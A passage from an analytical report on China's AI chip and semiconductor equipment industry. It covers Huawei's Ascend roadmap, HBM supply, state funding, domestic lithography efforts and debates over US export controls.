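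The two studies give nearly the same estimate of how many chips China's own HBM can support. But Epoch AI used SemiAnalysis's estimates of CXMT's production, so the agreement is weaker confirmation than if the studies were independent. The smuggling figures are even less certain. Epoch AI inferred them from unexplained rises in the revenue of two Samsung distributors, and calls the result "highly speculative".

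### The Ascend 950 and Huawei's giant systems

Huawei had the 950PR in mass production by the first quarter of 2026 and scheduled the 950DT for the fourth. Both use the same processor dies. On paper, the 950 performs 2,000 trillion operations a second on 4-bit numbers, against 13,500 trillion for Nvidia's B300, Epoch AI found. For tasks limited by memory, the B300 has only a twofold advantage over the 950DT. If a 950DT costs $20,000 and a B300 costs $40,000, as Epoch AI assumes, the two offer the same memory bandwidth per dollar. Huawei also competed on price with the earlier 910B, which had about a third of the H100's computing performance at a third of the price, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

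Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's total 2026 output will be equivalent to 880,000 H100s and Nvidia's to 23 million, so Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much as Nvidia. At the high end of the uncertainty range, the figure is still only 6 percent. But Nvidia supplies customers around the world, so the comparison is a better measure of Huawei as an industrial competitor than of whether China has enough chips for a particular purpose.

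Huawei tries to make up for its chips' weakness by connecting more of them. Its CloudMatrix 384 links 384 Ascends across 16 racks, whereas Nvidia's standard system links 72 processors in a single rack. Huawei planned to ship a much larger system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, in the fourth quarter of 2026. It has 8,192 chips in 128 racks. Based on the 4-bit figures, its raw computing power equals that of about 1,200 B300s, which would fill 17 of Nvidia's racks.

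Those chips still have to exchange data. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 processors can send data at full speed at the same time. Huawei cannot build a network like that for thousands of chips, so it arranges them in tiers, with 64 in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Neighbouring chips have fast, direct links, but data for a distant chip travels over shared connections that can become congested. Huawei advertises the speed at which each chip can send data into the network, but the speed at which data reaches another chip may be lower.

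Good software can keep most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. This works best for models built from many small "experts", only a few of which handle any given piece of text, because the experts can run on different chips and exchange short messages. But Huawei's software is much less mature than Nvidia's. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek tried to train a model called R2 on Ascends and went back to Nvidia after Huawei's own engineers could not complete a training run.

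### Huawei's plans to 2030

Huawei plans to release the Ascend 960 in 2027, the 970 in late 2028, the 980 in 2029 and the 990 in 2030. The company says performance will double with the 960 and again with the 970. Epoch AI expects the 960 to use the same SMIC process as the 950, N+3, and the 970 to use a process only about 20 percent denser. (It puts N+3 at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, well below the 155 million that Huawei gives for its phone chip.) Better manufacturing can therefore supply little of the gain, and most of it will have to come from larger dies or more dies in each package. Larger dies would bring back the yield problem that Huawei seems to have tried to avoid with the 950, and a bigger package wastes more good silicon each time assembly fails. Huawei does not plan to stack processor dies in an Ascend until the 990.

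If Huawei keeps to this schedule, the 970 will come close to a chip that Nvidia released in late 2024. Epoch AI therefore expects Huawei to remain three to four years behind through 2030. By 2028, Chinese HBM alone could support enough Ascends to equal about 1 million H100s a year, or 1 percent of Nvidia's expected output. That figure leaves out smuggled HBM and chips with slower memory, so Huawei's total could be higher. In an optimistic case for Chinese memory production, Huawei would reach 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, far below the nearly 100 million that Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028.

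The forecast depends on CXMT's expansion and on SMIC not getting much better machines before 2030. Under the forecast, more memory would also probably help Huawei less over time. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has access to 73 times as much usable HBM as China's producers can supply to Huawei in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, the computing power Nvidia gets from each gigabyte rises from about three times Huawei's to nine times.

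### Rivals and buyers

Other Chinese designers want the same memory and factory capacity. The best known is Cambricon, which Berman profiled in The Wire China's *Cambricon in the News* (2025). The brothers Chen Tianshi and Chen Yunji founded it in 2016 with early support from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, whose computing institute still holds shares. The US government restricted sales to Cambricon and ten of its subsidiaries in 2022. Berman's ownership chart includes another subsidiary, in Taizhou, that Cambricon set up in 2023.

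Cambricon's revenue had grown 44-fold in 2025, and its shares had risen sixfold in a year. Yeo and Li's *China AI chip leader Cambricon sees record earnings boost from DeepSeek* (2025) reports that it made a profit of 1.03 billion yuan in the period it reported that August, after a loss of 533 million a year earlier. Berman noted that Cambricon had never made an annual profit and had previously disclosed that one unnamed client provided four-fifths of its revenue. Its market value nevertheless rose from $87.5 billion at the time of the profile to 1 trillion yuan (about $147 billion) by July 2026, as reported in Yicai's *Chinese AI Chip Startup Cambricon Is First Star Market Stock to Hit* (2026). Cambricon's success could take some supply from Huawei. Epoch AI assumes that competition from Cambricon and others will reduce Huawei's share of CXMT's HBM from 75 percent in 2026 to 65 percent in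 2028.

Rachel Cheung compared China and the United States more broadly in a March 2026 cover story. She scored them on six factors and put the United States ahead on at least four, including semiconductors, data centres and industry revenue, according to the summary in The Wire China's *The Sino-U.S. AI Race* (2026). China was far ahead in electricity, adding twice Germany's generating capacity every year. That advantage matters for Huawei, whose large systems need many more chips, and so more power, for the same work. But a count of factors doesn't show how they affect one another. A shortage of chips, for example, also limits data centres and the models that run in them.

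Savannah Billman's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, published in The Wire China in June 2026, reported on military demand using WireScreen's examination of more than 3,800 Chinese procurement records from 2019 to 2025. Units and academies of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had asked for specific chip models 540 times, and nearly half of the requests were for two Nvidia chips, the A100 and A800. The A100 appeared in 177 records, more than any other model, although Washington had banned its sale to China in October 2022.

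Billman said the records do not establish whether restricted chips reached the military, but the headline of WireScreen's own press release, *PLA Has Been Acquiring America's Most Advanced AI Chips* (2026), went further. The tenders are good evidence that military buyers wanted Nvidia hardware, but not of how many Ascends those buyers were using. Nvidia told Billman that China had "more than enough domestic chips" for its military. Nvidia benefits from that argument because it weakens the case for restricting its sales.

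Civilian buyers have also preferred foreign chips. Billman cited Epoch AI research showing that developers had used Western hardware to train more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024. Beijing has since pushed companies towards domestic suppliers. Berman wrote in The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) that the United States now licenses some sales of Nvidia's H200, which is more powerful than any Ascend chip, but that Beijing has blocked Chinese companies from importing it. A US official told Congress in July 2026 that only a small number of sales had gone through.

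## Can state money and Chinese equipment makers replace foreign tools?

State money and Chinese equipment makers have replaced some foreign tools, but not the lithography machines SMIC needs for its advanced chips. In 2025 Chinese chip factories bought 35 percent of their equipment from domestic suppliers, up from about 10 percent three years earlier, according to industry association figures in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (2026). Since the end of 2025, Beijing has required factories to buy at least half the equipment for new capacity from Chinese suppliers.

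### How much the state has spent

According to Bloomberg's *Biden will need more than $52 billion to counter China in chips*, the Chinese government pledged $1.4 trillion over six years to chips, artificial intelligence, autonomous driving and similar fields. An early article in The Wire China overstated the chip funding by describing the full sum as a five-year commitment to the chip industry, and De Chant repeated the figure in 2021.

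The Big Fund is easier to measure. Fortune (2024) reported that it raised 138.7 billion yuan in 2014, 204.1 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The total is about $96 billion, or 7 percent of $1.4 trillion. But the fund is only one channel for state support. Local governments also subsidise factories, and state banks lend to them.

The fund buys shares in chip companies, so it can sell them later and reinvest the money. In the third phase, the finance ministry holds the largest stake, alongside state banks and investment firms with links to local governments. The government expects this phase to attract 1.38 trillion yuan of private investment, four times what the fund itself raised, according to Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?*

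Most of the money in the fund's first phase went into chip manufacturing. The second phase supported a wider range of suppliers, according to MERICS, a German think tank that studies China. The third concentrates on equipment, especially the supply chain for lithography.

In 2022 Chinese anti-corruption authorities opened investigations into Ding Wenwu, who ran the fund, and Lu Jun, who had headed the company that managed its investments. They also investigated Zhao Weiguo, a former chairman of Tsinghua Unigroup, which the fund had backed. Beijing still raised money for the fund's largest phase two years later.

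Poor coordination has also wasted money. In 2025, after President Trump asked Congress to repeal America's chip subsidies, The Wire China argued that Beijing, too, struggles to carry out coherent plans for important industries. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?*, by Jacob Wentz and Anita Lin, describes how local governments, universities and companies exaggerate their progress to win attention and funding from the central government. Their main example is a machine that officials in Hangzhou presented as a breakthrough in lithography. The machine draws circuits point by point with an electron beam, which is useful for research and making masks but far too slow for mass production.

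People inside the industry have made similar complaints. Tom's Hardware reported that in March 2026 a co-founder of SMIC and the heads of three other leading companies called China's toolmakers "small, fragmented, and weak" and asked for national consolidation. In Yicai Global's *China's Chipmaking Equipment Industry Faces Shake-Out After Players Multiply, Insiders Say*, an industry association official said that dozens of companies make much the same equipment. Mergers have begun. Liu (2026), in *Top China chip toolmakers consolidate to build national champions, defy US curbs*, reported that Piotech, which makes deposition machines, wanted to buy a smaller firm, Wuxi Shangji.

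The same month, China's chief economic planner promised to put as much as 1 trillion yuan into key technologies, according to Caixin Global (2026). This sum also covers commercial satellites and computing power, so, like the $1.4 trillion, it is not for chips alone.

### Self-sufficiency as a goal

Beijing issued an industrial plan called Made in China 2025 in 2015. The plan's best-known target for chips was to meet 70 percent of domestic demand by 2025. In 2020 Chinese companies made only about 6 percent of the chips the country used, De Chant wrote, and China spent more on imported chips than on foreign oil.

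Some Chinese experts doubted that the goal made sense. De Chant quotes Wei Shaojun, a Tsinghua University professor and board member of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, who asked a conference in November 2020, "Are we doing the right thing today?" Wei said China "has integrated into the global technology system and cannot go back". The following month, Washington put SMIC on the Entity List, which made it much harder to argue that Chinese companies should keep relying on foreign suppliers.

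China has done better with mature chips, for which its factories can still buy many foreign machines. Chinese companies adapted to serve carmakers when the pandemic disrupted supplies, and the country's chip exports have since passed 1 trillion yuan a year, according to MERICS. That total includes chips that foreign companies make or package in China, so it overstates what Chinese firms have achieved.

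Chinese memory makers have also gained ground. In the third quarter of 2026, CXMT took 9 percent of worldwide revenue from DRAM, the working memory in computers and phones. In the second quarter, Yangtze Memory (YMTC) ranked third in shipments of flash memory, which stores data. Wency Chen (2026) adds in *China's memory makers are catching up. What happens when they do?* that both companies still trail in yields, equipment and their most advanced products.

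Chip-design software is another weakness, because American firms supply most of what Chinese designers use. In 2025 Washington restricted its sale to China for several weeks, then lifted the restrictions as part of a trade agreement. Beijing is now directing part of the Big Fund's third phase towards domestic software. Empyrean, the best-known Chinese supplier, was among the companies that called for consolidation.

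### Etching, deposition and inspection

An advanced factory contains more than 500 pieces of equipment, an industry consultant told De Chant. Tom's Hardware gives these domestic shares for the main types in 2025:

| Equipment | What it does | Chinese makers | Domestic share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etching | Removes material from the wafer | AMEC, Naura | Over 40% |
| Deposition | Adds thin films to the wafer | Naura, Piotech | Over 40% |
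| Measurement and inspection | Checks dimensions and looks for defects | SiCarrier | 25% |
| Lithography | Prints the circuit pattern | SMEE, Yuliangsheng | 18% |

Etching and deposition are especially important to SMIC because multiple patterning uses extra rounds of both to make up for a weaker lithography machine. When the thickness of a film determines the distance between wires, the film must be extremely even across the wafer. The market shares don't show how many Chinese machines can do this at 7nm, since factories also buy such machines to make mature chips.

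Naura, the largest Chinese toolmaker, had revenue of 27.1 billion yuan in the first three quarters of 2025, up from 6.1 billion in all of 2020. Nikkei Asia ranked it sixth in the world. Tom's Hardware puts it fifth, ahead of KLA, the American leader in inspection. That seems wrong, because KLA's revenue was about $12 billion in its 2025 financial year, roughly three times Naura's for those three quarters. AMEC, best known for etching, increased both revenue and profit by more than 30 percent in 2025.

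Chinese chipmakers have accepted lower yields to help domestic equipment makers improve. Supply-chain executives told Nikkei Asia that domestic equipment had caused significant yield losses at SMIC and CXMT, but that both kept testing it. An engineer at Naura said chipmakers also give local suppliers the data and settings they use on foreign machines. Other executives said Chinese companies often buy foreign equipment to take it apart and study it.

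Inspection is harder to replace. Without precise measurements, a foundry can't tell which of its experiments have raised yields. SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company founded in 2021, is trying to fill this gap and several others. At a trade fair in March 2025, it showed about 30 tools for etching, deposition, measurement and testing. By September, investors reportedly valued it at 65 billion yuan.

### China's own lithography machines

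Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) has worked on lithography for more than 20 years. Its most advanced machine in regular production is for 90nm chips, and it has only 4 percent of the world market for i-line machines, an old type for mature chips, according to CSIS. One toolmaking executive told Nikkei Asia about visiting a factory where an SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year.

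In 2023 SMEE announced a machine for 28nm chips that uses immersion, the water-film technique of ASML's best DUV machines. Tom's Hardware says no factory has put it into production. In 2026 SMEE said customers were in the last stage of testing it, according to an online post quoted in TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Backs China's DUV Drive, with 12 Systems Targeted by End-2026* (2026).

In 2025, SMIC began testing an immersion machine from Yuliangsheng, a younger Shanghai company. The Financial Times compared the design to one that ASML introduced in 2008. The machine can reportedly print 28nm-class features in one exposure and reach 7nm with multiple patterning. For now, engineers are testing it on simpler chips.

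Reports differ on how many of these machines China will make. In July 2026 The Information and Reuters reported a plan for five in 2026 and 20 in 2027, led by Shanghai Aishengna, a state-owned company that had taken in engineers from Yuliangsheng and SMEE. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) said Aishengna had already delivered the first five. According to TrendForce, the Financial Times reported in September that Yuliangsheng had a target of 12 by the end of 2026. TrendForce also notes that the reports describe the projects differently. ASML shipped 131 immersion machines in 2025, according to Sterling's Reuters article *China's chip tool push shows ASML caught in US-China squeeze*.

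Even 20 machines could make a difference to SMIC. If they ran nonstop at half the speed SemiAnalysis assumed for SMIC's ASML machines, they would be enough for almost 20,000 7nm wafers a month. SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to be able to process 45,000 a month at the end of 2025. But the machines would also have to align successive masks precisely enough. Their makers have published no figures for speed or alignment, so nobody outside the project can judge whether they are suitable for 7nm production.

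The machines also contain foreign parts. The Financial Times reported that Yuliangsheng uses projection lenses from the German company Zeiss, but Zeiss said ASML was its only customer for lithography optics. The newspaper's sources suggested the lenses might come from China's second-hand market. If so, Yuliangsheng could build a few machines, but second-hand lenses would be a poor basis for making 20 a year. Other important components come from Japan, and Tom's Hardware attributes the low output planned for 2026 to delays in their supply.

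Light sources are another problem, because Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, and Cymer, an ASML subsidiary, dominate the market. The leading Chinese developer, RSLaser, has supplied lasers for SMEE's older machines. Factories also need a light-sensitive coating suited to immersion machines, and Chinese companies have less than 1 percent of that market, according to *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (James, 2026).

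### Huawei as coordinator

Huawei has invested in companies that make several of these missing parts. Its venture capital arm, Habo, backs RSLaser and Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which makes precision optics. Huawei is also testing Yuliangsheng's machine on its own production lines. Bernstein analyst Lin Qingyuan told the Financial Times that this is "a project management role" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*). A new machine needs suppliers who will develop parts for it and a factory willing to risk using it, and Huawei has enough money and influence to bring them together.

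Huawei's exact relationship with the toolmakers is unclear. Yuliangsheng was once part of SiCarrier. The Financial Times says SiCarrier has close technical and business ties to Huawei, but Huawei denies any affiliation with it. American Affairs, a policy journal, reports that other Chinese companies are uneasy about how much of the industry Huawei now influences. It also reports that SMIC has been under pressure to make Huawei's most advanced designs by pushing ASML machines beyond their intended limits, with low and inconsistent yields.

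Huawei also coordinates China's attempt to build an EUV machine, Reuters reported in December 2025. Early that year, engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype that could produce EUV light, but it had not yet printed a wafer. One Chinese research team has produced about 100 watts of EUV light, compared with roughly 600 in ASML's production machines. A weaker source means longer exposures and so fewer wafers an hour. Beijing wants working chips from the machine by 2028, but Reuters's sources thought 2030 was more realistic.

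### Stockpiles of foreign machines

China has gained time by stockpiling foreign equipment. In August 2024 Aaron Mc Nicholas reported in The Wire China that almost half of ASML's sales so far that year had gone to China, which had been the company's largest customer for four quarters in a row. ASML could still sell older DUV machines there without restriction. Weak demand from other countries also raised China's share.

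That share has since fallen, from 41 percent of ASML's machine sales in 2024 to an expected 20 percent of its revenue in 2026, mainly because of ASML's growth elsewhere. ASML sold China €8.92 billion of machines in 2024 and expects about €9 billion of revenue there in 2026. The second figure includes servicing, so machine sales to China may have fallen somewhat.

CXMT and YMTC have bought enough DUV machines to cover three years of expansion, according to a September 2026 Financial Times report cited in 自由時報's *中國國產DUV還沒問世！兩大廠商驚曝囤積ASML曝光機三年用量* (2026). This gives the two memory makers some protection if sales stop, but does not protect SMIC in the same way. It helps with new sanctions only if the companies can keep the machines running without ASML's engineers and spare parts.

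Marc Hijink, who wrote a book about ASML, told Mc Nicholas that ending the company's servicing of machines in China would be like "pulling the plug". The Dutch government was reluctant to end it because that would breach ASML's contracts. Chinese factories have been preparing for a cutoff by hiring outside engineers and buying parts on the grey market.

### Stacking chips to make up for weaker machines

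In May 2026, He Tingbo, who heads Huawei's chip business, proposed a way to keep improving chips without EUV. It uses LogicFolding, the stacking method that Huawei first used in the Kirin 9050 Pro. Huawei calls the theory behind it the Tau Scaling Law.

The theory takes its name from a measure of delay. The time a signal needs to travel along a simple wire depends on the wire's resistance, R, and its capacitance, C, which is how much charge it holds:

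τ = R × C

A wire's resistance and capacitance both increase with its length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the delay. If a designer splits a square circuit evenly between two layers, each layer needs half the area and its sides are about 29 percent shorter. If the longest wires shrink by the same proportion, their delay falls by half. The gain on a real chip is smaller, because designers already add amplifiers to long wires and signals need time to cross between the layers.

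Huawei plans to make 1.4nm chips this way by 2031, three years after TSMC expects to start producing its own, according to Fortune's *Huawei touts chip breakthrough to shorten gap with TSMC* (2026). Huawei presumably means that its chips will match the density of a 1.4nm process. Fortune estimated that Huawei was about five years behind TSMC in 2026. SMIC's shares rose more than 18 percent after the announcement.

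Stacking can't make up for everything EUV provides. It doesn't make the transistors smaller or more efficient, and a chip with two dies takes up more of SMIC's limited capacity. If 80 percent of dies work and a factory bonds them without testing first, both dies will work in only 64 percent of pairs. Heat is also harder to remove from a stack, which matters most for AI processors. Perhaps for these reasons, Huawei does not plan to stack the processor dies in its Ascend chips until 2030. TSMC can also stack dies, and its dies are better than SMIC's.

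The method also requires its own equipment. Hybrid bonding joins the tiny copper contacts on two dies directly, so the surfaces must be extremely flat and line up precisely. Hsiao (2026) reports in *Chinese chip toolmakers buy into hybrid bonding* that China's largest toolmakers are buying their way into this business. Foreign companies, including ASML, are also pursuing it.

### Would tighter controls help or hurt?

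The MATCH Act, introduced in Congress in April 2026, would ban selling immersion machines to leading Chinese chipmakers and servicing the ones they already have. It would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt similar rules. By late November the proposal was part of the Senate's defence bill but was not yet law, according to the pseudonymous blog *Lithography War* (@lithos_graphein, 2026).

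Critics argue that the controls have created a market for Chinese toolmakers. A factory would normally reject a slow, unproven machine, but it may accept one if Washington could cut off the alternative. Sanne van der Lugt of the Leiden Asia Center told Reuters that American controls had "successfully created a business case for Chinese lithography". ASML's finance chief said in October that the MATCH Act would speed up China's development of rival machines, according to the state-run Global Times (Zhang, 2026, *ASML calls US restrictions on DUV sales to China counterproductive*). ASML has an interest in saying so, but the growth of Naura and AMEC since 2019 supports the argument.

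The case for tighter controls is that demand alone doesn't produce a good lithography machine. China was trying to build one long before the restrictions, and CSIS argues that heavy state investment still hasn't brought EUV within reach. Lin Burn-Jeng, a former TSMC executive and lithography expert, told Nikkei Asia that toolmakers also need experience and support from chipmakers. Controls have given Chinese toolmakers much more support, but experience takes longer to acquire.

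China may be able to meet its own needs without matching ASML. Didier Scemama, an analyst at BofA Global Research, thought China could take five, 10 or 15 years to make progress in lithography, and that the result was unlikely to be competitive but would be "good enough for China". The consultant John Lee told Mc Nicholas that China would have limited advanced capacity for the foreseeable future, though by some estimates its existing factories could meet much of its immediate economic and military need.

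Those factories still depend on ASML, so a ban on servicing would do more immediate damage than a ban on new sales. @lithos_graphein estimates that China has 350 advanced lithography machines in operation. At the planned 2027 rate of 20 a year, Chinese companies would need more than 17 years to replace them all. They will probably increase production well before then, but if a servicing ban came in the next few years, they would have few machines to offer.
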